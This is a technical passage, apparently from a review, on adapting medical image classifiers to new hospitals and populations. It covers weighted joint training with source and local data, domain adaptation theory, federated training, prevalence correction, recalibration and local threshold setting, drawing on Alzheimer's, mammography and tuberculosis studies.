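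The objection has less force against the classifier that Lu, Chen and colleagues tested in Beijing. It was pretrained to identify sex, and most hospitals scan both men and women, so knowing the hospital would have helped little. When the team trained it on ADNI, they tested it each time on sites excluded from the training data. All the Beijing images came from a single scanner, so differences between scanners could not have separated patients from controls. The scanner could still have shifted everyone's scores up or down together, which would leave the AUC unchanged but worsen the calibration. The excess of expected over observed cases in Beijing is compatible with such a shift.

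Training a model to ignore which hospital a scan came from is a possible remedy, but *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that it can also remove real medical information. If one hospital's patients are older or have more advanced disease, some of what distinguishes its scans is the disease itself. A hospital that adopts a model unchanged therefore has to test it on its own patients. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, a lead researcher on a 2024 study of bias in medical imaging models, recommends evaluating any external model thoroughly on local data, because a model that is fair on the developers' patients may not be fair on the hospital's. Zhang adds that hospitals with enough data should train models on their own patients.

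## The case for training on source and local data together

Direct transfer and fine-tuning both start from a trained network and don't require the source scans used to train it. Wang and colleagues argue that developers should keep those scans and train on them jointly with the local cases, because a trained network has already discarded information that may matter for the new group of patients.

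The argument is that a trained model is a summary of its training data, and may leave out anything that didn't help to separate patients from healthy people in the source cohort. Suppose hippocampal size was enough to diagnose nearly everyone in that cohort, so the network learned to ignore the thickness of the temporal cortex, which the disease also reduces. At the new hospital, healthy people have smaller hippocampi, so cortical thickness is the better guide. Fifty local cases may be too few for the network to learn this. The source scans include hundreds of examples of diseased cortex, but the trained network may have kept almost none of that information.

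No calculation on a summary can recover information the summary left out, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality. Wang and colleagues conclude from it that a model needs both some labelled cases from the target group and the source cases themselves, because a source-trained model's weights alone are not enough. They argue that, in principle, joint training does at least as well as adapting a source-trained model.

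The inequality does not determine how much information a network loses. A network with millions of weights can retain far more information than its task required, which is why features learned from everyday photographs help with brain scans. Only experiments can show whether the loss is large or trivial.

### Weighting the cases

A developer who simply pools 1,000 source cases with 50 local ones gets a training set that is less than 5% local. Wang and colleagues let the developer decide how much the local cases count. Their method, weighted empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model's weights θ to minimise

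L(θ) = −((1−α)/m) Σ log p_θ(y|x) over the m source cases − (α/n) Σ log p_θ(y|x) over the n local cases.

Here p_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct diagnosis. A case adds little to the total if that probability is high (−log 0.9 is 0.11) and a lot if it is low (−log 0.1 is 2.30). The constant α, between 0 and 1, is the local cases' combined share of the total weight, so each source case has weight (1−α)/m and each local case has weight α/n.

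With 1,000 source cases and 50 local ones, α = 0.05 gives each source case a weight of 0.00095 and each local case 0.001, so they count about equally, as in plain pooling. At α = 0.3 the weights are 0.0007 and 0.006, so a local case counts about 8.6 times as much as a source case. At α = 0 the model trains only on the source cases, and at α = 1 only on the local ones.

### Bias from the source, noise from the local cases

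The source cases are plentiful, but they bias the model because they come from a different population. The local cases come from the right population, but with only 50 of them, the model will learn chance patterns as if they were real. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, an early paper on the problem, describes the source set as large but inaccurate and the target (local) set as small but accurate.

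Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a jointly trained classifier can do on the target group. Apart from a term for sampling error in measuring D, the limit is

error ≤ best + C·√(α²/n + (1−α)²/m) + 2(1−α)(D/2 + λ).

The left side is the share of target patients that the classifier gets wrong, and "best" is the lowest error that any classifier of the same type could reach on them. C grows with the flexibility of the classifier. D measures how differently classifiers of that type can behave on the two groups. λ is the lowest sum of errors on the two groups that any single classifier of that type could reach. The limit can fail for an unlucky sample, with a small probability that the developer sets in advance.

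The square-root term is the noise, and the last term is the bias. The table gives both for 1,000 source and 50 local cases. Its third column gives the number of equally weighted cases that would produce the same noise.

| α | Weight of a local case relative to a source case | Noise equivalent to | Source bias remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 cases | 100% |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1,050 cases | 95% |
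| 0.3 | 8.6 | 437 cases | 70% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 190 cases | 50% |
| 0.91 | 200 | 60 cases | 9% |
| 1 | local cases only | 50 cases | 0% |

Raising α from 0.05 to 0.3 removes about a quarter of the bias, but the model becomes as noisy as one trained on fewer than half as many cases. Overall, this helps if the groups differ a lot but hurts if they are nearly alike.

Ben-David and colleagues worked out which α makes the limit as low as possible. Above a certain number of local cases, the best choice is α = 1, which ignores the source data however much there is. This threshold is proportional to the classifier's complexity and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the groups. It was about 3,130 in their example, which sorted product reviews into positive and negative using 1,600 word features. With that threshold, the formula gives α ≈ 0.07 for a hospital with 1,000 source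 and 50 local cases, which is close to plain pooling. If the groups differed enough to lower the threshold to 100, the best α for the same hospital would be about 0.25.

Developers should not use these numbers to set α for a brain scan classifier, because Ben-David and colleagues had far too little data for the limit to be numerically meaningful. They used it to predict the shape of the results. As predicted, test error was lowest at an intermediate α, and the best α rose as they added target reviews. In practice, a developer tries several values of α and keeps the one that performs best on validation patients.

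The term λ matters most when doctors in the two cohorts would diagnose the same patient differently. No single classifier can match both sets of diagnoses, and extra source cases pull it further toward those of the source doctors. It is impractical for a hospital to check for this, because estimating λ takes so many local diagnoses that the hospital would no longer need the source data. It can roughly estimate D from scans without diagnoses, by training a classifier to tell source scans from its own. If that classifier does no better than guessing, D is probably small.

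### The result in Alzheimer's disease

Wang and colleagues assembled data on 15,363 people from 20 studies. The Alzheimer's result comes from 2,095 of them (1,038 patients and 1,057 controls) from ADNI, Penn's memory clinic, the Australian AIBL study and OASIS. They used the rest to test the method on schizophrenia (1,019 people), on estimating a healthy person's age from brain scans (11,601), and on predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's (648).

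For each target group, the training set was all of a source group plus 10% of the target group, and the test set was 80% of the target group. Most of the results come from ensembles, which combine the predictions of neural networks, decision trees and other models. The ensembles did better than neural networks alone in every group.

The paper's abstract gives an AUC above 0.95 for Alzheimer's disease in all target groups, but in the full results three of the 14 groups fall short even with the best source group for each: men (0.937), people over 80 (0.939) and Asian participants (0.949). More groups fall short with a less suitable source group. These AUCs are still high, and using 20% of the target group instead of 10% made no significant difference.

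Excluding transfers from the 28 Asian participants, the largest gain came from a transfer between studies. A model trained on the Penn patients scored 0.886 on the Australian ones, and adding about 21 Australians to its training set raised the score to 0.993. The Australian study differed from Penn's clinic in its scanners and in how it recruited and diagnosed people, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of these differences. As the table shows, there was little or no gain in transfers from white participants to Black and Asian ones, which most hospitals outside Europe and North America would need. The brain-age figures are average errors in years, so lower is better.

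| Task | Target group (people) | White participants only | White participants and 10% of target group | 80% of target group only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, AUC | Black (225) | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.967 |
| Alzheimer's, AUC | Asian (28) | 0.959 | 0.949 | 0.888 |
| Brain age, error | Black (899) | 4.84 | 4.85 | 4.90 |
| Brain age, error | Asian (126) | 4.74 | 4.54 | 5.15 |

Joint training helped in one of the four rows, by a fifth of a year. The unchanged model already matched or beat a model trained on the target group alone in every row except the first, where it was 0.002 behind. This fits the distances between groups that Wang and colleagues measured, which were broadly smaller for race than for sex or age. They trained a network to recognise which group each person belonged to, then compared the groups' average features. ADNI's first wave and its later ones were 0.26 apart, although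 they came from the same American study, while men and women were 0.17 apart. The distances for Asian participants are less reliable, because the network had only 28 of them to learn from.

### Three Asian participants

The Alzheimer's data included only 28 Asian participants, so the 10% added to the training set was about three people. Wang and colleagues tried ten values of α from 0.5 to 0.91, although under their theory α should be well below 1 when source cases greatly outnumber local ones. With 1,537 white participants and three Asian ones, an α of 0.5 gives each Asian participant about 500 times the weight of a white one, and 0.91 gives about 5,000 times, so the model was bound to fit those three people closely, including anything peculiar to them.

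This may be why the AUC for Asian participants fell from 0.959 to 0.949. (One passage of the paper lists them among the groups that gained, but the full results show the fall.) Chance could also explain it. The test set held about 22 Asian participants. If half had the disease, there were 121 patient-control pairs to rank, and ranking about one pair differently would change the AUC by 0.01. The MCI results are even noisier. The model trained on white participants scored a perfect 1.0 at predicting which Asian participants would progress to Alzheimer's, but the whole MCI dataset contained only 11 Asian people.

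Wang and colleagues had the same problem in their brain-age work, where adding local data weakened one correlation with cognitive scores. They attributed this to an inadequate search for α, since extra data should never make a model worse. Letting α go as low as its value under plain pooling would have guarded against this. A hospital that copies the method should include zero in its search, along with values near n/(m+n), the share of its own cases in the combined set.

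Training on Asian participants only and testing on white ones gave an AUC of 0.793 for the ensemble and 0.365 for the neural network, which is worse than guessing. Training on white participants and testing on Asian ones gave the ensemble an AUC of 0.959. The size of the source group can explain this asymmetry, because 28 Asian participants are far too few to train a network. The distance between the two groups can't explain it, because it is the same in both directions. Adding 10% of the white participants to the training set raised the ensemble's AUC to 0.926, but those were about 154 people, so the source group had become the smaller part of the training set. The low AUCs are evidence about small samples and give almost no information about whether Asian and white brains differ.

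Wang and colleagues also checked whether the models treated groups equally, using two measures that are zero for a perfectly fair model. The demographic parity difference compares the share of people marked positive in each group, and the equalised odds difference compares the error rates. Joint training gave lower values of both than the ensembles and neural networks trained without local cases, for sex, age, race and study. Demographic parity is an awkward target for dementia, though, because if Alzheimer's is more common in one group, a model that is right about everyone will mark more of that group positive and appear unfair. Equalised odds avoids this problem, but for Asian participants it is calculated from the same two dozen people.

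### What went into the models

Software reduced each MRI scan to the volumes of 145 brain regions and the volume of white-matter damage. Wang and colleagues used these volumes as inputs instead of the scans themselves, along with age, sex, race, variants of the APOE gene that affect the risk of Alzheimer's, health measures such as blood pressure, and the Mini-Mental State Examination score.

The cognitive score makes the task easier than reading a scan, because doctors use such tests to diagnose dementia, and ADNI used this one to decide whom to enroll. A model given the score is partly predicting the diagnosis from the evidence used to make it. Trained on the Australian participants, the ensemble reached an AUC of 0.999, whereas the image-only classifier later tested in Beijing scored 0.966 on people from the same study. The two used different selections of people, but the extra inputs probably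 account for some of the gap. They may also have contributed to the high scores after transfer, since a cognitive score of 15 out of 30 suggests dementia in Australia as well as in the United States.

Almost half the participants (1,027 of 2,095) were missing a Mini-Mental score. Wang and colleagues replaced each missing score with a typical value and added an input indicating that it had been missing. If clinics tested patients more or less often than healthy volunteers, the model could have used a missing score as a clue to the diagnosis. It would lose that advantage at a hospital with complete records.

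Weighted joint training works for any kind of model, but the AUCs apply less well to a hospital that has only images. Wang and colleagues defend the use of measured volumes, arguing that networks trained on raw scans have not reliably outperformed models that use volumes and are more easily thrown off by irrelevant variation when the dataset is small.

### Looking for features common to both groups

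Some alternatives to joint training need source data and local scans but usually no local diagnoses. They rest on another result from Ben-David and colleagues, that a classifier's error on the target group is at most its error on the source group plus D/2 + λ. A developer can reduce D by changing the features the classifier uses. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*, a 2014 paper, proposes learning features that don't reveal which group a scan came from. A discriminator network tests this by predicting the group from the features, as in the Nigerian chest X-ray work.

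Wang and colleagues object that this can remove evidence of the disease, since brains shrink with age as well as with Alzheimer's. Differences in prevalence create another problem. Suppose half of the source cohort has Alzheimer's but only one in ten local patients does. If training makes the two sets of features indistinguishable, the classifier must mark the same share of people positive in both groups. A classifier that is perfect on the source will then mark 50 of every 100 local patients positive, at least 40 of them wrongly.

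Weighted joint training consistently beat eight other methods on the same data, none of which did significantly better than plain training on the source group. Of the eight, IRM tries to learn features for which one final classifier is best in every source group. DANN, JAN, JDOT and DALN match the source and target distributions in different ways. TENT, SHOT and TAST adjust a trained model on target cases without diagnoses, for example by making its predictions more confident.

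The comparison was uneven because weighted joint training uses local diagnoses, while none of the eight other methods does in its usual form. The result is good evidence that a small number of labelled local cases help more than clever use of unlabelled ones. It is weaker evidence that developers must keep the source data, because the comparison did not include ordinary fine-tuning on the same labelled cases, which would have tested that claim directly.

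Developers can also encourage a network to learn general features without using any target data. Lteif, Sreerama and colleagues (2024) did this in *Disease‐driven domain generalization for neuroimaging‐based assessment of Alzheimer's disease*, using MRI scans alone, from 7,433 people in four cohorts. They trained a network on one cohort and recorded which parts of the brain contributed most to its correct answers. They then trained another network to concentrate on those parts, and tested it on the other cohorts. It performed about as well as existing methods, and the regions it relied on more closely matched the damage found after death in 23 participants. But its map of important regions comes entirely from the source cohort, so it can't correct for a population in which the disease appears in other parts of the brain.

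### When a second hospital's scans do harm

Joint training carries the same risk as pooling scans from many hospitals, that the network learns to recognise the hospital. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured the harm in chest X-ray classifiers. Using four public collections and nine diagnostic labels, they trained one network on a single hospital's X-rays and another on X-rays from that hospital and a second one. They tested both networks on patients from both hospitals, divided into four groups by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and recorded each network's accuracy in its worst group.

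Adding X-rays from a second hospital to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though that hospital was also in the test. The likely cause is a difference in prevalence. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the X-rays in one collection and 1.3% in another, so a network that can identify the hospital can reduce its errors by giving every patient in the second collection a lower score. In 37 of the 47 cases, the errors matched this shortcut, with accuracy rising for patients who could be classified correctly from the hospital alone and falling for the rest. The extra data almost always helped with an enlarged heart, which is easy to see, but seldom with pneumonia.

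The local AUC may not reveal this shortcut, because it stays the same if the network lowers every local patient's score equally. Wang and colleagues report AUCs for Alzheimer's disease, so their results could hide the effect, but their patients and controls were fairly balanced within each study, which would have kept the effect small.

A hospital can reduce the risk by collecting local cases with the same disease prevalence as the source set, or by weighting patients and controls to match. Compton and colleagues discarded X-rays until the two hospitals had equal prevalence. This often helped, but in some cases the network trained on balanced data did worse than one trained on a single hospital's data or on both hospitals' data without balancing.

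Pooling can help one group and hurt another, even within ADNI. *Domain adaptation techniques preserve model accuracy across MRI imaging modalities* (Patwa, 2022), a student poster supervised by one of Wang's co-authors, compared models trained on ADNI's first wave (369 people), its later waves (433) and both. Pooling raised accuracy from 0.942 to 0.977 on people from the later waves but lowered it from 0.919 to 0.892 on people from the first wave. Giving the target group's cases more weight is meant to prevent this kind of loss.

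### Keeping the source scans or only the model

Wang and colleagues compared weighted joint training with training on the source alone, so their main results don't show how much of the gain came from the weighting and how much from adding local cases. Lal Khakpoor, van der Vliet and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Domain Adaptation Mitigates Cross-Ethnicity Prediction Error in Neuroimaging-Based Cognitive Prediction*, compared simple pooling with four adaptation methods in American children aged nine and ten. They trained models on white participants to predict cognitive test scores from 80 kinds of MRI measurement, one at a time. They then added between 10 and 100 African American participants using each approach and tested on other African American children.

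Weighted joint training, with local cases holding a share of 0.8, did best, and it beat pooling with as few as 10 local participants. The gain was largest for the measurements on which the white-trained model had done worst on African American children (the correlation was 0.79), chiefly those of brain structure. Where that model had already transferred well, as with measurements of how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together, adaptation did not help or made results slightly worse. In Wang's transfers from white participants, there was likewise little loss to recover and little gain.

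An α of 0.8 with 10 local cases is far higher than Ben-David's formula would give for two similar groups. The high α may have worked because the white-trained models were wrong by a roughly constant amount for African American children, an error that a few local cases would be enough to correct.

Two of the other methods help test whether the source scans are needed, because they use only the finished source model. One gives the source model's prediction to a new local model as an extra input. The other averages the weights of the source model and a model trained on local cases. Over samples of 30 to 100 local participants, their total reductions in error were 11.10 and 10.99 respectively, against 11.75 for weighted joint training. A third method, which uses the source cases but repeatedly reduces the weight of those that contradict the local pattern, achieved 10.78. Using the source data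 therefore increased the reduction in error by about 6% at best. With fewer than 30 local participants, the two methods that used only the finished model were unstable, so the source data may matter more to a hospital with very few cases.

These were simple linear models that predicted a test score, and they may discard more or less information than a deep network that diagnoses disease. eLife's reviewers called the evidence incomplete in the assessment published with the study, and asked for further tests of how well the models generalise.

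### When the source scans can't leave

Joint training needs the source scans, which many hospitals cannot get. Wang and colleagues published their code, but they used the data under licence, and others can get it only on request and with permission. A hospital might have to negotiate with several studies, and a company that sells a classifier may refuse to share its training images. The New York mammography team released its network's weights, which are enough for fine-tuning but not for joint training. Source scans are easier to get for Alzheimer's disease because ADNI shares its scans widely.

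Federated training offers a way round this by moving the model between institutions and leaving the scans where they are. A central computer sends the current weights to each site. Each site calculates, from its own scans, the direction in which the weights should change, and sends back only that. The central computer combines the answers, adjusts the weights and starts again. The method suits the weighted objective well, because the slope of the combined error is

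g = (1−α)·g_source + α·g_local,

where each part depends on one site's scans alone. If the sites exchange slopes at every step, the result is in principle the same model that pooled data would have produced. To save communication, sites usually take many steps on their own before combining their weights, and then the match is only approximate. The source institution also has to run its part of the training each time a new hospital wants an adapted model, which is a lot to ask of the owner of a finished study.

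Recent evidence on federated tools doesn't yet show whether sites can train a diagnostic model jointly without sharing scans. *Dante* (2026) describes a tool for training models within Dafne, a federated framework for outlining organs in scans, but its transfer experiments tested only fine-tuning for segmentation. They pretrained a network on one public collection and fine-tuned it on eight patients from another, with two more for validation. The best version reached an overlap score of 0.957, where 1 is a perfect match with the expert's outline.

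The source institution could instead release a substitute for its scans, either synthetic images from a generator trained on the real ones or a stored list of features for each patient. By Wang and colleagues' argument, both are summaries that lack whatever the generator or feature extractor failed to capture. They may still contain much more information than the weights of a classifier trained for one diagnosis. The brain volumes in Wang's study are stored features, about 145 numbers per person, and a table of them is easier to share than thousands of scans. Age, race and genetic variants in the same table could identify someone, so the institution would need consent to include them or would have to leave them out. The receiving hospital would also have to measure its own patients' scans with the same software, because different programs can give different volumes for the same hippocampus.

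## The case for correcting probabilities and thresholds only

Fine-tuning needs the source network's weights, and joint training needs the source scans. A hospital that buys a commercial classifier usually gets neither, only a score for each scan. Supporters of correcting only probabilities and thresholds argue that these scores are often enough. If the classifier still ranks sick local patients mostly above healthy ones, the features it learned still work. Only its probabilities and threshold are wrong, and a developer can fix those by estimating one or two numbers, compared with 2,049 for retraining just the last layer of a ResNet-50.

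Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography classifier at 12 London screening sites without letting it influence any decision. They had set its thresholds on images from around 2016. On images from 2023 and 2024, the AUC was still 0.98, but the classifier would have called back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the thresholds without changing the weights, and the classifier's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

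### Correcting for prevalence

When the only change is in how common the disease is, the correction follows from Bayes' theorem. It is easiest to write in odds, p/(1−p):

odds of disease given scan x = prior odds × p(x|disease)/p(x|healthy).

The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the scan, π/(1−π) for a prevalence of π. The last factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more typical the scan is of patients than of healthy people. If patients look the same in both places, and so do healthy people, the likelihood ratio of any scan is the same too. The developer then only has to replace the source prior odds with the target ones:

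target odds = source odds × [π_t/(1−π_t)] / [π_s/(1−π_s)].

If a classifier is trained on data in which 50% of people have Alzheimer's and used in a clinic where 10% do, its scores can be corrected using the prior odds. A score of 0.60 means odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The prior odds are 1 in the training data and 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 in the clinic, so the corrected odds are 1.5/9 = 0.167, which is a probability of 0.167/1.167, or about 0.14. A person whose scan the classifier marked as probable Alzheimer's therefore has about a one-in-seven chance of having it. The score would have to be 0.90 for the chance to be even.

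The same arithmetic gives the threshold. If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, marking as positive everyone whose probability is at least 1/(1+9) = 0.10 minimizes expected harm. In this clinic, a true probability of 0.10 corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.50.

Godau and colleagues tested a correction of this kind on 30 medical image classification tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023). They fitted a scale and a bias to the scores of source cases, weighting each case by the prevalence of its class in the target population divided by its prevalence in the source population. In the clinic above, each patient would count 0.2 and each healthy person 1.8. The method needs the hospital's prevalence but none of its diagnosed scans. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), the longer account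 of the work, reports that ignoring a change in prevalence can severely harm calibration, the choice of threshold and estimates of performance, and that correcting for it could lead to better decisions than current practice. The method assumes that the disease looks the same in both places, so a hospital whose scanners and patients also differ may not get the same benefit.

A hospital that doesn't know its disease prevalence can estimate it from undiagnosed scans. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a procedure that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. It starts from the source prevalence, corrects every score using the current estimate, takes the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles.

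Suppose half the scans used to train a classifier showed disease. It scores every scan either 0.9 or 0.1, and is right for 90% of people with the disease and 90% of people without it. In a clinic where 10% of people have the disease, 18% of scans will score 0.9. The average score, 0.24, is the first estimate of the clinic's prevalence. Correcting the scores for that prevalence lowers the average to 0.16, and repeating the correction with each new average gives 0.13, then 0.12, approaching 0.10. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* also found that developers can estimate prevalence accurately and reliably from the data, without extra diagnoses.

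The procedure needs scores that were well calibrated in the source cohort, but networks are often overconfident. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides all log odds by one constant. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* found that this can leave the average predicted probability of a class systematically different from that class's true share, and recommends calibration methods that also correct this bias.

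### When the prevalence formula fails

The formula fails whenever the appearance of the disease, or of healthy people, also differs. Suppose the new clinic sees patients at an earlier stage. The slightly shrunken hippocampus that scored 0.60 is now twice as common among patients as in the source cohort, but no more common among healthy people. The scan's likelihood ratio is therefore 3 instead of 1.5, and the true probability of disease is 0.25, not 0.14. The formula has no term for this change, an example of the manifestation shift described by Castro and colleagues.

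The formula also depends on the direction of cause and effect. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the formula's assumption makes no sense in weather forecasting, because today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain. If rain becomes more common, atmospheric conditions have changed, and the forecast for any given set of conditions is still right. The formula mostly suits diagnosis, because the disease produces what appears on the scan. It is less suited to predicting what will happen to a patient.

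### Re-estimating the intercept and slope

With some diagnosed local cases, a developer can measure the correction instead of deducing it. Let z be the log odds of the classifier's score. Logistic regression on the local cases finds the two numbers in

corrected log odds = a + b·z

that make the local diagnoses most probable. The intercept, a, moves everyone's risk up or down together. The slope, b, spreads the scores out or draws them in. A classifier that is already calibrated on local patients needs a = 0 and b = 1. A slope below 1 means that its scores are too extreme, the usual result of overfitting. Developers with few cases can fix b at 1 and estimate the intercept alone. The prevalence formula is a special case with b = 1 and a equal to the logarithm of the ratio of prior odds, or −2.2 for the 10% clinic.

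*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples that test the prevalence formula against measured corrections. Both are clinical models that use a few measurements instead of images. One predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. In the hospital patients used to develop it, 20% of cancers were indolent, compared with 49% among 278 men from a Rotterdam screening study. The formula gives an intercept of about 1.4, which multiplies the odds by 3.9. The measured intercept was 2.58, which multiplies them by 13, so the formula would have left the predictions far too low.

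The other model predicts death within six months of a brain injury. In the drug trials that supplied the development data, 24% of patients died, compared with 34% in a European survey, so the formula would have raised every patient's predicted odds of death by more than half. The measured intercept was −0.01, so no correction was needed. The survey patients were probably worse injured, and the model's predictions already reflected this through their age, movement and pupil reactions.

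The prostate example also supports estimating few numbers. Re-estimating the intercept alone gave good calibration, since the slope was already 1.01. When Vergouwe and colleagues re-estimated the intercept and all seven coefficients, the model overfitted, and its slope on new patients would have been about 0.86. With only the first 100 men, it would have been 0.76. To choose between updates, they propose testing in sequence whether the full revision fits significantly better than the original model, than a new intercept alone, and than a new intercept and slope. The developer adopts the full revision only if it passes all three tests, and otherwise uses the simpler model from the first comparison it fails.

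Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, similarly found that re-estimating only one or two numbers was preferable unless the sample was fairly large. They updated a model that predicted death after a heart attack, using samples that ranged from 200 patients, 14 of whom had died, to 10,000 patients.

*Transferable conditional brain charts link cortico-subcortical structure to Alzheimer's disease progression* (Sharma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in brain MRI. It uses data from 21,351 healthy people at 216 sites to chart normal cortical thickness, then applies the charts to six new sites. Before any correction, the charts overestimated thickness at every new site, but the spread was about right. With 20 local healthy people, re-estimating only the intercept for average thickness improved the fit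 by a median of 6.0%, against 3.6% for re-estimating all four intercepts, which also cover the spread and shape of the distribution. With 100 people, re-estimating all four was slightly better, at 7.8% against 7.3%. Correcting with far fewer than 20 people sometimes made the charts worse than leaving them uncorrected. The study tested charts rather than classifiers, but it needed only healthy volunteers, whom a hospital can often recruit more easily than patients.

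Recalibration on local cases can look better than it is when it is tested on the same patients used to fit it. *Machine Learning-Based Survival Prediction in Early-Stage Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026) applied a survival model based on clinical data to a Chinese cohort. The model predicted that 22.9% of patients would die within five years, but 9.1% did. After recalibration, the ratio of predicted to observed deaths fell from 2.519 to 1.000. Logistic regression with an intercept always makes the average prediction match the observed rate in the patients it was fitted to, so the 1.000 doesn't show how accurate the recalibrated model would be for anyone else. A fair test needs other patients from the same population.

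Calibrating on source patients is not a substitute for calibrating on local ones. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperature scaling to chest X-ray networks on their source data, then tested them on another collection. Overall calibration improved slightly, but the networks' confidence in their wrong answers got worse in every configuration. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared calibration methods on eight tasks. Methods designed for population shift did not necessarily do much better than simpler ones, and better calibration after a shift often came with worse calibration on the source data.

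### Choosing a threshold for a required sensitivity

Many uses need only a yes or no, so the hospital can set the threshold directly without correcting the probabilities. In tuberculosis screening, for example, software scores each chest X-ray, and people who score above the threshold give sputum for a laboratory test. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* notes that the World Health Organization (WHO) advises against using the same threshold score in all contexts. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, WHO guidance is to choose a target sensitivity and then find the local threshold that reaches it.

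Changing the threshold alone can substantially change a classifier's sensitivity and specificity. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 52,835 people screened in Uganda with commercial software. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, the estimated sensitivity was 79.1% and the estimated specificity was 94.8%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the estimated sensitivity to 89.9% and reduced the estimated specificity to 83.6%. The paper also cites a South African analysis in which a threshold of 0.18 gave a sensitivity of 90%.

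These estimates assume that 0.1% of people scoring below 0.1 had tuberculosis, because Sung and colleagues did not ask them for sputum to test. If the true share was 0.3%, sensitivity at the 0.1 threshold would be 74.5% rather than 89.9%. A hospital that confirms the diagnosis only in people with high scores will therefore tend to overestimate the classifier's sensitivity and set its threshold too high.

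To set a threshold, a developer sorts the local patients who have the disease by score. With 20 of them and a target sensitivity of 90%, a threshold at the third-lowest score catches 18, but it will catch a smaller share of new ones on average. The 20 scores divide the scale into 21 gaps, and a new patient with the disease is equally likely to fall in any of them. Three gaps lie below the threshold, so the expected sensitivity is 18/21, or 86%. Using the second-lowest score raises it to 90%.

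The developer should also test the threshold on patients whose data were not used to choose it. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) drew a few slides at random from a new hospital, used them to set the threshold for 90% sensitivity, tested it on the remaining slides, and repeated this process 200 times. The repetition shows how much the result depends on which patients are used to set the threshold. By contrast, Lu, Chen and colleagues tested their 0.38 threshold in Beijing on the same scans they had used to set it.

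Because Kelly and colleagues had no cancer diagnoses yet when they reset their thresholds, they aimed for a call-back rate no more than two percentage points above that of the first human reader. This method is quick, but it assumes that the human rate is a sensible target. After the change, the classifier still called back 10% of women at the second service, compared with 4.7% for the human readers.

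A threshold can also become unsuitable when the imaging system changes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes a British programme where the vendor's threshold produced a recall rate of 48.3%. Local calibration cut this to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled it.

### Scanners that move the scores

Scanner changes are a common reason for resetting thresholds, and a hospital can sometimes correct for them without knowing any patients' diagnoses. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes replacing each new score with the source score at the same percentile. If 90% of scans from the new machine score below 0.4, and 90% of source scans score below 0.7, a new score of 0.4 becomes 0.7.

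One study trained a mammography network on 12,285 British cases and set its threshold on images from Hologic machines so that sensitivity equalled specificity. It then applied the network to images from Siemens and GE machines in Britain and IMS Giotto machines in Hungary, each time using 1,000 cases without diagnostic labels to fit the correction and 2,500 others to test it. The correction raised Youden's index from 0.295 to 0.651 in Hungary. The index hardly changed on the Siemens (0.599 to 0.594) and GE (0.644 to 0.640) machines, because the correction there only restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity. About 250 cases were enough to fit the correction. Because the country and the machine changed together in Hungary, the result there cannot show how much of the problem came from the machine.

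Rank matching and estimating prevalence from undiagnosed scans rely on opposite assumptions. Suppose scores at a new hospital are higher on average than at the source. Prevalence estimation treats the whole rise as more disease, whereas rank matching treats it as an effect of the scanner and removes it. Scores from undiagnosed scans are often not enough to tell which is right, so Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of the shift is unknown. If the hospital knows its prevalence, it can resample the source scores to match that prevalence before aligning them. *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* (2025) used a related approach to move a pathology model to outside cohorts, including one from Australia. Its linear rescaling requires an estimate of the local average risk score, which developers can calculate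 from ordinary clinical information.

When diagnoses are available, each machine can have its own threshold. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial classifier, which scores from 0 to 100, on 22,673 Swiss mammograms that included 130 cancers.

| Machine | Flagged at shared threshold of 23 | Sensitivity | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Sensitivity |
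|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

Separate thresholds cut the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised overall sensitivity from 83.8% to 85.4%. Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to measure these results, so the gain is probably somewhat smaller in practice.

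### What rescoring cannot repair

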